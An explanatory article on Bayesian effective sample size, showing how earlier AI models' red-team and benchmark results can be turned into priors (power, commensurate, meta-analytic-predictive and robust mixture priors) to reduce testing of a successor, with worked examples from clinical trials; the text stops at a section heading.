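# How Many Evaluation Trials Earlier Models' Results Are Worth: Effective Sample Size in Certifying a New AI System

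## Trials, priors and the rule for passing a model

Before an AI model goes into use, its developer or an outside evaluator runs it against a large set of test prompts and counts the failures. Most new models have a predecessor that went through similar tests, so the developer may already have thousands of scored results on older versions. Using Bayesian statistics, an analyst can turn these results into a prior, which is a probability distribution for the new model's failure rate, and update it as new results come in. The effective sample size (ESS) of the prior is the number of new test results it is worth. The idea comes from clinical research, where statisticians use records of past studies to put fewer patients in a control group. AI developers similarly want to know whether they can run 200 fewer tests on the next model if the record on earlier models is worth 200 results.

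Cost is one reason to ask how many trials earlier models' results are worth. A single task for an AI agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, according to *HiBayES*, which presents a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. At $300 a run, 200 runs cost $60,000, and a developer pays that again for every version it tests.

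### Trials, rates and Bayes' rule

A trial is one scored run of a model on a benchmark item or a red-team attempt (a deliberate effort to make the model misbehave). A trial is clean if the scorer records no failure. The attack success rate, p, is the probability that an attempt picked at random from a stated population makes the model fail.

The definition includes the stated population because the observed rate depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate also depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and that changing any of them can change the rate while the model stays the same. The rate is also an average, so a low attack success rate can hide a prompt that works on almost every attempt. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*,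 Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts. The model refused most of them nearly every time, but the analysis gave a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

The analyst cannot observe p directly, but can use Bayes' rule to infer it from the failures and clean trials. For each candidate value of p, the analyst multiplies its prior probability by the probability of the observed results if that value were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled products form the posterior. Suppose that p could only be 0.5% or 2%, that both values are equally likely beforehand, and that 100 trials all come out clean. The probability of that result is 0.995^100, or about 0.61, if p is 0.5%, and 0.98^100, or about 0.13, if p is 2%. The posterior probability that p is 0.5% is then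 0.61/(0.61 + 0.13), or about 82%.

### A prior as a count of trials

A real failure rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior has to cover the whole range. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1).

Its mean is a/(a+b), and Beta(1,1) is flat, which makes every rate equally plausible at the start. If the model fails r times in n independent trials, the probability of that result is proportional to p^r × (1−p)^(n−r). Multiplying the two expressions only adds the exponents, and the posterior is

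Beta(a+r, b+n−r).

The update adds the number of failures to the first parameter and the number of clean trials to the second. A prior that keeps its mathematical form after such an update is called a conjugate prior, and the analyst can compute the result without numerical integration.

Each new trial raises the sum of the two parameters by exactly one, whatever its result. It is natural, then, to read a+b as the number of trials already in the prior. The posterior mean leads to the same reading, since

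(a+r)/(a+b+n) = [(a+b)/(a+b+n)] × [a/(a+b)] + [n/(a+b+n)] × [r/n].

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed failure rate, with weights proportional to a+b and n. For example, with a Beta(2,98) prior, whose mean is 2%, and 100 trials without a failure, the prior and the data have equal weight, so the posterior mean is 1%, halfway between 2% and zero. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, give both arguments for taking a+b as the standard ESS of a Beta prior.

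A prior's effective sample size, a+b, need not be close to the number of old trials behind it. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) condensed about 17.7 million public test responses into Beta priors for predicting an AI system's performance on a new benchmark, then fixed a+b at two. After 31 new results, the prior had only 6.1% of the weight in the estimate. They also tried other sums from 0.5 to 32. Two gave the smallest prediction error, and 32 gave an error about 14% higher. More surprisingly, a prior centred on 50% did marginally better than one centred on the historical average. This is weak evidence against borrowing from a direct predecessor, because the history pooled many unlike systems and benchmarks, and the method had no model-specific average to use for 46 of the 79 test cases.

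### How much one trial is worth

An ESS needs a unit, the information in one trial, and for priors outside the Beta family the unit takes some care. The standard measure is Fisher information: how much an analyst can expect to learn about the unknown rate from a single trial. To compute it, take the logarithm of the probability of the outcome, differentiate twice with respect to the rate, change the sign, and average over the possible outcomes. With y equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean trial, the logarithm is y ln p + (1−y) ln(1−p). Two derivatives and a change of sign give y/p² + (1−y)/(1−p)². Since y averages p, the result is

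1/p + 1/(1−p) = 1/(p(1−p)).

Information from independent trials adds up, so n trials give a total of n/(p(1−p)). This is the reciprocal of the variance of the observed failure rate, as the textbook *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) notes, so more information means a more precise estimate.

Statisticians often prefer to work with the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), instead of p. A rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, 1% is about −4.6 and 0.1% about −6.9. The scale has no end points, which makes it convenient for bell-shaped distributions, and it spreads out the small rates that matter in safety testing. Fisher information changes with the scale. The conversion rule, which *Thermodynamic efficiency of contagions* (2018) states in the course of an analysis of epidemics, is to multiply by the square of the derivative of the old parameter with respect to the new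 one. Here that derivative is p(1−p), and the information in one trial becomes

[p(1−p)]² × 1/(p(1−p)) = p(1−p).

Trials that carry more information on the probability scale carry less on the log-odds scale. At a true rate of 1%, one trial carries about 101 units of information on the probability scale and 0.0099 on the log-odds scale; at 50%, it carries 4 and 0.25. A trial at 1% is therefore about 25 times as informative as a trial at 50% on the probability scale, and about one twenty-fifth as informative on the log-odds scale. The choice of scale doesn't matter for a Beta prior with the a+b count, but it does when an analyst has to divide the information in some other prior by the information in one trial.

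### A pass rule, and 298 clean trials

Suppose an evaluator passes a model if there is at least a 95% posterior probability that its attack success rate is below 1%. In automated driving, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists rules like this, based on the posterior probability that a parameter lies below a set limit, among the usual Bayesian pass criteria.

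With a flat prior, Beta(1,1), and n trials without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, n+1), and the probability that the failure rate is 1% or more is 0.99^(n+1). The rule requires this probability to be 0.05 or less. Since 0.99^298 is 0.05004 and 0.99^299 is 0.0495, n+1 must be at least 299, so the model needs 298 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the total rises to 472 trials.

Kaur gets almost the same figure without a prior. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99^n chance of producing n clean trials in a row, and this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299. With the flat prior, one fewer trial is enough, because the prior's second parameter already counts as one clean trial.

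Many statisticians use another neutral starting point, Jeffreys' prior, which for a failure rate is Beta(½,½) and puts more of its probability close to zero than the flat prior does. (The driving paper objects to the corresponding prior for accident rates because this extra weight near zero departs from indifference.) With Jeffreys' prior the model needs only 191 clean trials, over a hundred fewer than with the flat prior, even though the a+b count is one trial for Jeffreys' prior and two for the flat prior. The count measures how much information a prior holds, but not whether that information favours failure rates above or below the limit.

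### Why error bars fail here

The more familiar way to report uncertainty is to give the observed failure rate, r/n, with normal-theory error bars of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of r/n × (1−r/n)/n. When there are no failures, the standard error is zero, however few the trials. Ten trials without a failure would therefore give an estimated failure rate of zero with no margin of error, though a model that fails one time in twenty has no failures in ten trials about 60% of the time.

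The problem extends beyond this extreme case. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal-theory interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the Beta posterior with a flat prior did well at every size. The simulation favoured them somewhat because it drew the true rates from the flat distribution that the prior assumed. In further runs with mostly strong or mostly weak models, their coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal-theory intervals.

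A few hundred trials is a reasonable sample for measuring a failure rate near 50%, but a small one for a rate near 1%. At a 1% failure rate, 300 trials produce three failures on average, and 100 trials produce none more than a third of the time.

The Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula from 1927, also handled this well in the simulations by Bowyer and his co-authors. Unlike the Wilson interval, the Bayesian calculation lets evaluators include earlier evidence, but Bowyer and his co-authors recommend flat priors. They caution that an informative prior shortens the error bars reliably only if it matches the true distribution of rates, which evaluators seldom know.

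The arithmetic also requires the trials, old and new, to be independent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates with 100 problems from ten templates, ten variants of each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. The textbook correction divides the number of problems by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the 100 problems from ten templates are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Similarly, an evaluator who reaches 298 attempts by rewording thirty jailbreak prompts may have far fewer than 298 independent trials.

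### What 200 borrowed trials would buy

Suppose the predecessor completed 200 trials of the same kind without a failure. If the evaluator counts them in full, the flat prior becomes Beta(1,201), and before the successor is tested, there is an 87% probability that its failure rate is below 1%. The second parameter still has to reach 299, but that now takes 98 clean trials instead of 298, about two thirds fewer.

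| Prior | What it could represent | ESS (a+b) | Clean trials needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½,½) | Jeffreys' prior | 1 | 191 |
| Beta(1,1) | Flat prior | 2 | 298 |
| Beta(2,98) | Flat prior plus 98 predecessor trials with one failure | 100 | 374 |
| Beta(1,201) | Flat prior plus 200 clean predecessor trials | 202 | 98 |

Counting old trials in full assumes that the predecessor and successor have the same failure rate. On that assumption, 298 clean trials on the predecessor would certify the successor without any testing. The driving paper warns that even small software changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably and make earlier results unrepresentative, which is why statisticians usually discount borrowed data. Even when the old results are a fair guide, a plan of 98 trials passes more bad models than a plan of 298.

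Language-model researchers have begun to test how far such borrowing helps. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated eight models with known success rates on 30 questions, perturbed each one to imitate an update, and ranked the updated models using a few new trials per question plus some old trials at full weight. A little old data improved the ranking when new trials were scarce. Sixteen old trials per question also helped at first, but as new results accumulated they made the ranking worse than using new trials alone, because they still counted in full even though the true ranking had changed in about 86% of the simulated updates. Hariri and colleagues leave the right number of old trials to future work. Because they simulated the models and studied ranking, their numbers do not transfer to a 1% limit, but the pattern probably does.

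Earlier models' results can make a small sample more informative, but the new model still needs some trials of its own. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) placed new models in a ranking of six earlier GPT-series models that they had already run ten times on every question. Twenty questions were enough for a stable placement, but with ten or fewer, the most likely position had a probability below 50%.

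Other methods use old results to choose which questions to ask the new model. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports intervals of similar width with up to five times fewer queries this way. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build intervals that remain valid even when earlier models give poor predictions. Poor predictions make the intervals shrink more slowly, though, and plain random sampling of questions sometimes did better than their adaptive rules. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) likewise warns that historical data may be less of an advantage when a new model differs greatly from the old ones. A misleading history wastes queries in Hsu and Shekhar's design, but it directly affects the verdict in the Beta(1,201) calculation, which counts the 200 old trials as if they had been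 run on the successor.

An evaluator who wants the shorter test therefore has to answer two questions. The first is how many trials' worth of information a prior contains when it comes from models similar but not identical to the successor. The second is whether the evaluator may leave out that many trials if everyone agrees on the number.

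## How earlier results are turned into a prior

An evaluator could ignore earlier models' results and start every successor from a flat prior, Beta(1,1), which puts 99% of its probability on failure rates of 1% or more. If a developer's last three models each failed on well under 1% of attempts, nobody believes the fourth is 99% likely to fail at least 1% of the time, yet much of a 298-trial test would go toward overcoming that assumption.

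The other half of the case for borrowing comes from medicine. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of applying results from one group of patients to another, such as from adults to children. Researchers have an ethical duty to enrol as few children as possible, so discarding relevant adult data does harm. Wasted red-team attempts matter less, but they take time and money, and the developer has already paid for the old results. Doubt about the relevance of those results doesn't justify ignoring them completely, because an analyst can discount them. An evaluator who gives them zero weight is also choosing a discount, one that assumes the earlier model's results hold no information about the new model.

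This argument supports giving earlier results some credit but doesn't determine how much. Wang and colleagues count 218 methods, 184 of them Bayesian, in 159 papers, so medical statisticians have not settled on one. AI researchers have started to use related tools. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by pooling information across coding tasks, though not across model generations. Many of the Bayesian methods are variants of four priors, which differ mainly in what determines the discount on earlier results and who has to choose it.

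### The power prior: a fraction of each old trial

To build a power prior, the analyst takes the probability of the old results as a function of the failure rate, raises it to a power a₀ between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by an initial prior. For failures and clean trials this takes one line of arithmetic. If the initial prior is Beta(c,d) and the predecessor had x failures and y clean trials, the result is

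Beta(c + a₀x, d + a₀y),

the form that *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives for patients in earlier studies. With a₀ = 0.5, two old trials count as one new trial. The predecessor's 200 clean trials turn the flat prior into Beta(1,101), and the successor needs 198 clean trials, against 98 with full credit and 298 with none.

The evaluator has to choose a₀. Zhu, Izem and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Controlled Trials*, call this challenging because nobody knows beforehand how compatible the old and new data are. The evaluator can instead treat a₀ as unknown, give it a prior, and let the new results update it. This requires rescaling the power prior to integrate to one for every value of a₀, which gives a normalised power prior. Zhu and colleagues report that this method adapts poorly because the data contain very little information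 about a₀.

In practice, the analyst's prior on a₀ determines most of the discount, because the old and new models provide only one comparison between two rates, however many trials lie behind each rate. Suppose a₀ has a flat prior, with mean 0.5, and the predecessor had 200 clean trials. If the successor then completes 100 clean trials, in perfect agreement with the predecessor, the mean of a₀ rises to 0.61. Even an endless run of clean trials from the successor would raise it only to about two thirds.

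A power prior can also give earlier results too much credit when there are many of them. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximate effective sample size of a power prior as the weight a₀ times the number of old observations. Even at a weight of 15%, 2,000 clean trials on the predecessor add 300 clean trials to the prior, and the successor passes the 1% rule before anyone has tested it.

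### The commensurate prior: a step from the old rate to the new one

The power prior gives the old evidence less weight but still assumes that both models have the same failure rate. The commensurate prior allows the rates to differ. The analyst first estimates the predecessor's log-odds of failure from its own trials, then gives the successor's log-odds a normal distribution centred on the predecessor's, with a chosen precision (the reciprocal of the variance). Averaging over the uncertainty about the predecessor gives the prior for the successor. With a high precision, the analyst assumes that the two rates are probably close, and the old results strongly affect the prior. As the precision approaches zero, their effect disappears.

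Analysts often give the precision a prior with two parts, a narrow spike at a high value and a broad slab at low ones, and let the data shift the weight between them. Chen and colleagues use a spike near 200 and a slab spread roughly evenly from 0 to 3. They note that the size of the precision is hard to interpret in general, so it helps to convert it to failure rates. If the predecessor fails 1% of the time, a precision of 200 puts the successor's failure rate between 0.87% and 1.15% with 95% probability, while a precision of 1 puts it between 0.14% and 6.7%. Chen and colleagues advise analysts to scrutinise the settings for each problem. An evaluator who keeps the software's default is in effect using a discount that the package's developers chose.

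### The meta-analytic-predictive prior: generations as draws from one distribution

With several earlier models, an analyst can try to estimate how much generations differ instead of assuming it. This is the idea behind the meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior. The model has two levels. Each earlier generation has its own true failure rate, which produced its observed failures. The log-odds of those rates, and of the successor's rate, are draws from one normal distribution:

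θ₁, …, θ_J, θ_new ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

Here J is the number of earlier generations, μ is the typical log-odds, and τ is the heterogeneity, the standard deviation of true log-odds across generations. The analyst gives μ a vague prior and τ a more carefully chosen one, then fits the model to the old results. The distribution that the fitted model implies for θ_new is the MAP prior.

This prior has no simple formula, so the computer draws a large random sample from it. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes software that fits a weighted mixture of a few Beta distributions to the sample, which makes updating on new trials simple arithmetic again. Apart from small errors in the fit, the posterior is the same as in a joint analysis of the old and new results. Chen and colleagues point out that the two-stage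 version lets the analyst write down the entire prior before seeing any new data. A developer therefore can't adjust the discount after a disappointing test.

The discount in a MAP prior depends on τ, J, and the number of old trials. The analyst chooses a prior for the heterogeneity τ rather than setting the discount directly, because the old results contain some information about τ.

For a single predecessor the three priors are really one. Wang and colleagues show that, with normally distributed estimates and known τ, a MAP prior equals a commensurate prior with precision 1/(2τ²). It also equals a power prior with

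a₀ = 1/(1 + 2τ²/σ²),

where σ² is the sampling variance of the old estimate. This exposes what is odd about a fixed fraction. Take a failure rate of 1% and τ = 0.5. The matching a₀ is 0.50 if the predecessor had 200 trials, 0.09 if it had 2,000, and 0.01 if it had 20,000. An evaluator who keeps a₀ at 0.5 whatever the size of the archive is implicitly assuming that two models become more alike as someone runs more tests on the older one.

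### A ceiling on the credit

In a MAP prior, by contrast, the credit levels off. Suppose that the analyst knows τ, and that σ_h² is the sampling variance of the estimated log-odds for generation h. In the formula that Wang and colleagues give, the successor's log-odds have prior variance

1/(w₁ + … + w_J) + τ², where w_h = 1/(σ_h² + τ²).

The first term is the uncertainty about the common mean, and the second is the successor's own departure from it. More trials on the old models shrink every σ_h² towards zero, and each weight w_h rises towards 1/τ² but never beyond. The weights then add up to J/τ², and the variance falls to

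τ²/J + τ² = τ²(1 + 1/J).

Further testing on the old models cannot reduce the prior's variance below a certain floor. With one predecessor the floor is 2τ², which agrees with the expression in *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* for a treatment effect borrowed from a single earlier study.

The maximum number of trials the prior can be worth is its precision at the minimum variance, divided by the information in one trial. With three generations and τ = 0.5, the minimum variance is 0.25 × 4/3 = 1/3, so the precision is 3. At a rate of 1%, one trial provides 0.0099 units of information on the log-odds scale, so the prior is worth at most 3/0.0099, or about 303 trials. If τ is 1, the minimum variance is 4/3 and the maximum falls to about 76 trials.

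| Earlier generations, each with unlimited trials | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 808 | 202 | 51 |
| 3 | 1,212 | 303 | 76 |
| 10 | 1,469 | 367 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 1,616 | 404 | 101 |

The figures are based on the information in one trial at the prior's median rate, here 1%. Other definitions of ESS give different numbers for the same prior, but under any of them, doubling τ divides the credit by four, while going from three generations to ten increases it by only about a fifth.

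The first few hundred old trials provide most of the credit. With τ = 0.5 and three generations, 200 old trials on each model, 600 in all, are worth about 201 new ones. This figure is rough because 200 trials at a 1% failure rate produce only two failures on average, too few for the normal approximation to work well. The credit rises to 275 with 3,000 old trials in total and to 300 with 30,000. A developer with a huge archive should therefore expect little more credit than one with a moderate archive if both use the same τ.

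The same division shows that the commensurate prior's spike, with a precision of 200, is worth about 20,000 trials at a 1% failure rate. That is far more than anyone would run on the successor.

The ceiling also depends on the failure rate. At 0.1%, a trial carries only about a tenth as much information on the log-odds scale as at 1%, so the prior with variance 1/3 is worth about 3,000 trials instead of 303. The ceiling limits how much a large archive can count, but the prior can still decide the verdict by itself. If the predecessors' typical rate is 1%, the prior gives the successor an even chance of being below the 1% limit. If their typical rate is 0.39% or less, the same variance gives at least a 95% chance, and the successor passes without being tested.

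### Why three generations are too few to estimate τ

The calculations so far treat τ as known, but with three earlier models, an analyst has only three numbers from which to estimate it, even with unlimited trials on each model. If the three log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval for τ, from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, runs from 0.26 to 3.1. The ceiling is about 1,100 trials if τ is 0.26 and eight if τ is 3.1.

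Weber and colleagues call the choice of prior for τ crucial when there are fewer than five earlier studies. Neuenschwander and colleagues warn against a uniform prior with a large upper limit, because it puts so much probability on implausibly large differences that the analyst practically discards the old data. They use a half-normal distribution with scale 1, the positive half of a bell curve, whose central 95% runs from 0.03 to 2.24. That range is reasonable for medical studies, but for three model generations with a 1% failure rate, it means the most the earlier results can be worth ranges from about 84,000 trials down to 15. The three observed rates narrow this range somewhat, mostly by making very small values of τ less credible when the rates visibly differ. There is no obvious reason why a prior that suits placebo groups should suit successive language models, so an evaluator who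 adopts it should at least show how the verdict changes with other scales.

### Eight old trials and six new placebo patients

For example, investigators in a trial of the drug secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease, had data from eight earlier trials with a total of 513 placebo patients. The share of these patients who responded ranged from 12% to 37% across the trials. Neuenschwander and colleagues later computed a MAP prior from these counts, with a mean response rate of 26% and a 95% interval from 11% to 46%. They put its ESS at 36 or 38, depending on how many Beta distributions they used to approximate it, which is about 7% of the 513 patients. Other definitions of ESS gave values from 26 to 91.

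The ceiling formula explains the size of the loss. Weber and colleagues' median estimate of τ is 0.355, which gives a ceiling of about 37 patients with eight studies and a response rate of 26%. The match is partly luck, because the real analysis also allows for limited patient numbers and for uncertainty about τ. That uncertainty was large even with eight studies, more than twice the number of comparable model generations that most evaluators will have. The 95% interval for τ ran from 0.04 to 0.87.

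The investigators used the credit to give more patients the drug, assigning 24 to secukinumab and only six to placebo. The prior for the placebo response rate was Beta(11,32). Fifteen of the 24 patients responded on the drug and one of the six on placebo, and the trial met its criterion for success. With the prior included, the estimated placebo response rate was 12/49, or about 24%, compared with one in six from the new patients alone.

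This trial is a precedent for using old data to reduce the number of new observations in a real decision, but it is a limited precedent for certification. It was an early trial meant to show whether the drug worked at all, and it borrowed data only for the comparison group, so nobody had to infer the new drug's effect from older drugs. In AI certification, the borrowed results stand in for tests of the changed system itself.

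### When the generations come in order

The MAP model treats the generations as exchangeable, meaning that their order holds no information. If the first and third models had the same number of trials, their results are treated as equally informative about the fourth. This assumption is a sensible starting point for eight placebo groups, but AI models come in a sequence, and each one is often built from the one before it.

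Suppose three generations of models failed 4%, 2% and 1% of their trials, each with so many trials that sampling error is negligible. If the models are exchangeable, the best guess for the fourth's failure rate is the average on the log-odds scale, about 2%. An analyst who thinks each model differs from its predecessor by a random step would guess 1%, and one who extends the trend would guess 0.5%. The same record can therefore lead to priors on opposite sides of the limit, depending on the assumption.

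Earlier results can be worth fewer trials if the models are treated as a sequence instead of as exchangeable. In the exchangeable model with τ = 0.5, the difference between any two generations has variance 2τ², or 0.5. If each step in the sequence has that same variance and the latest model has unlimited trials, the older ones add nothing to the prediction, and the ceiling at a 1% rate is 202 trials instead of 303. If there is also a steady drift of unknown size, the analyst must estimate it from the two steps already taken, which multiplies the variance by 1.5 and reduces the ceiling to about 135. So more than half of the 303 trials may come from the assumption that order doesn't matter.

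Medical statisticians use the term outcome drift for differences in results between old and new studies that remain after the analyst has matched the patients on everything measured. Chen and colleagues give the example of a standard treatment whose results improve as doctors become more skilled at it. An evaluator can do the equivalent of matching by running the same prompts on both models, which removes differences in the mix of attempts but not differences caused by a change in the model. The size of such changes in real AI systems has to be measured, and three or four data points in a sequence are rarely enough to distinguish a drift from a random step.

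### The robust mixture: a stated chance that the record is irrelevant

Since any of these models may be wrong, many statisticians add an escape route. The robust MAP prior is a weighted average of two distributions,

(1 − w) × MAP prior + w × vague prior.

Weber and colleagues interpret w as the probability that the old information is irrelevant to the new study, and use 0.2 in their worked example. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* uses Beta(1,1) for the vague part. The analyst fixes w in advance, though Wang and colleagues mention a proposal for the regulator to set it. Bayes' rule then updates w according to how well each part of the mixture predicted the new results.

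The weight has a large effect on the ESS. Neuenschwander and colleagues analysed a trial with ten subtypes of sarcoma, a cancer, one of which had only two patients. Full borrowing from the other nine subtypes raised the information about that subtype to the equivalent of 54 patients. A 10% weight on the possibility that the subtypes were unrelated reduced this to 43, and a 50% weight reduced it to 18.

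Under the 1% pass rule, the same hedge adds few trials to the number a successor with no failures needs. Let Beta(1,201), the flat prior plus 200 clean predecessor trials, stand in for the MAP prior, and let Beta(1,1) be the vague part, with weight w = 0.2. If the successor fails five times in 100 trials, the weight on the vague part rises from 20% to 49%, so the old record counts for less. If all 100 trials are clean, that weight falls to 0.4%. The successor needs 100 clean trials to pass, two more than without the hedge. With w = 0.5, it needs 106.

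This happens because the flat prior, Beta(1,1), gives 100 clean trials a probability of only about 1%, so a clean run looks like strong evidence that the old record was relevant. But a successor that fails 1.2% of the time, which is above the limit, has a 30% chance of producing 100 clean trials. The mixture therefore protects the evaluator against a successor far worse than its predecessors, but hardly at all against one whose failure rate is slightly above the limit.

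A less vague alternative makes the hedge more effective. If the second part of the mixture is Beta(1,19), which has a mean failure rate of 5%, a clean run is more likely under it, and at w = 0.5 the successor needs 158 clean trials instead of 106. An evaluator who wants the hedge to make a difference therefore has to choose a plausible bad case as well as a weight.

### A simulation with older model versions

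Hariri and colleagues simulated eight synthetic models on 30 questions to show what happens when an analyst leaves out the discount. They tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 old trials per question, and ran 50,000 simulated updates for every combination of old and new trials. For each update, they drew new success probabilities from a slightly shifted distribution. The old and new true rankings were still similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means identical.

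Using four or fewer old trials improved the ranking from the first new trial onward, and the analysis without old data did not catch up until about five new trials per question. Using eight or sixteen old trials improved the ranking at first but made it worse later.

Old results can be worth only a limited number of new trials because an update changes the model's success rate. By a rough calculation from the simulation's settings, a middling model's average success rate changes by about 5.7 percentage points (one standard deviation) in an update. One new trial on each of the 30 questions measures that average with a standard error of about 8.8 points. Perfect knowledge of the old average is therefore worth about (8.8/5.7)², or 2.4, new trials per question. Counting 16 old trials per question as 16 new ones gives them several times the weight that even an unlimited number should get.

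The break-even point is specific to this simulation, because Hariri and colleagues chose the size of the update. The milder the update, the more old trials it would justify using. The models' average success rates also lay between 30% and 75%, where a few trials per question soon outweigh the prior. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that a different kind of prior, a language model's estimate of a system's accuracy, also soon stopped mattering. The estimate reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 0.250 to 0.221 before the first answer, but made almost no difference after about seven answers. At a 1% failure rate, however, seven trials without a failure barely change the estimate. A prior worth 300 trials still has half the weight after 300 new ones, so a mistaken discount would distort the estimate throughout a test of that length.

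## Definitions based on spread or curvature, and why they disagree

The figure of 303 trials for three model generations is the prior's precision divided by the information in one trial at a failure rate of 1%. Other reasonable calculations give different figures for the same prior. For a Beta prior, most statisticians accept a+b as the ESS. A MAP prior, a robust mixture or a normal distribution on the log-odds scale has no such parameters to add, so its ESS depends on how the analyst defines information, as Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026) point out in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*.

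ESS values can influence which prior people choose. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2014) describes a meeting at which fifteen specialists agreed on priors for a trial in a rare blood-vessel disease of children. The statisticians showed them the ESS of the proposed priors, which influenced the final choice because the group wanted to temper the strength of its opinion about how the two treatments compared. If the statisticians had used a formula that gave half the ESS, the group might not have tempered that opinion.

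Most of the older definitions measure either how wide the prior is overall or how sharply it curves at one point.

### Matching the overall spread

The variance-ratio definition looks for the number of trials that would estimate the unknown rate as precisely as the prior already does. Write θ for the unknown parameter, on whichever scale the analyst has chosen, and I(θ) for the Fisher information in one trial. An estimate from N trials has a variance of about 1/(N × I(θ)). This depends on the unknown θ, so the analyst averages it over the prior (written E), sets it equal to the prior's variance, and solves for N:

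ESS(variance ratio) = E[1/I(θ)] / Var(θ).

The precision ratio uses the reciprocals of the same quantities:

ESS(precision ratio) = [1/Var(θ)] / E[I(θ)].

Both formulas use the same overall spread for the prior, but the precision ratio averages the information in a trial, while the variance ratio averages its reciprocal. The average of a reciprocal is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average, so on any one scale the variance ratio is at least as large as the precision ratio. The two are equal if a trial carries the same information whatever the true value, which is the case for normally distributed measurements of known variance but not for failure counts.

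*Incorporating historical control information in ANCOVA models using the meta‐analytic‐predictive approach* describes an older variance-ratio method. The analyst computes the prior's variance twice, first with the heterogeneity τ set to zero and then with its estimated value, and multiplies the number of old observations by the ratio of the first variance to the second. For three generations of 200 trials each, with a 1% failure rate and τ = 0.5, this gives 201 trials, the same as dividing the prior's precision by the information in one trial. The method assumes that the prior is roughly normal.

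An ESS definition's name doesn't reliably indicate how the ESS is calculated. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) calculates its "precision-based" ESS by matching the width of the 95% credible interval rather than by using the precision ratio.

### Matching the curvature at one point

Another way to measure a prior's information is by the curvature of its log density. This curvature, J(θ), is the negative second derivative of the log prior density with respect to θ. For a normal prior, J(θ) is one over the variance everywhere, but for other priors it varies with θ and is large where the density has a sharp peak.

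*Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (Morita, Thall and Müller, 2008) gives the best-known definition based on curvature. It counts the trials needed to get from almost no information to the original prior. The analyst first constructs a vague prior with the same mean and a much larger variance. For Beta(a,b) this is Beta(a/c, b/c), with c set to a very large number such as 10,000. For each candidate sample size m from zero upward, the analyst then calculates the posterior's curvature at the prior mean after m trials, averaged over the results that the original prior predicts. The ESS is the m at which this average is closest to the original prior's curvature at the same point. Where no formula exists, the analyst simulates the trials by computer.

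For example, the prior Beta(3,7) has a mean of 0.3, and its curvature there is 2/0.3² + 6/0.7², or 34.47. The vague prior has a curvature of −13.15 at the same point, negative because its density is U-shaped. Each trial adds 1/0.3 + 1/0.7, or 4.76. Ten trials raise the vague prior's curvature to 34.47, matching that of Beta(3,7), so the ESS is 10, which is also a+b.

Morita and his co-authors tried the mode instead of the mean, variances instead of curvatures, and other measures of distance, and kept the version that best reproduced the accepted answers in standard cases. Because they selected the method for matching answers such as a+b, that match is no evidence that the method gives the right answer for a prior with no accepted ESS.

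They also compared their method with one based on spread, in a model that relates a drug's dose to the chance of a toxic reaction. With fairly informative priors, their method gave an ESS of 37.1. The spread-based method found the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the prior on the chance of toxicity at each of six doses, then added its two parameters, which gave an average ESS of 18.2. They called this method crude, but the correct ESS for this example isn't known, so the comparison can't show which number is better.

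Pennello and Thompson, in a 2008 paper on reviewing Bayesian trials of medical devices, used a simpler form. As Neuenschwander and colleagues present it, the analyst drops the vague prior, moves from the mean to the mode (the most probable value), and needs only one division:

ESS(Pennello-Thompson) = J(mode) / I(mode).

### Clarke's implicit data

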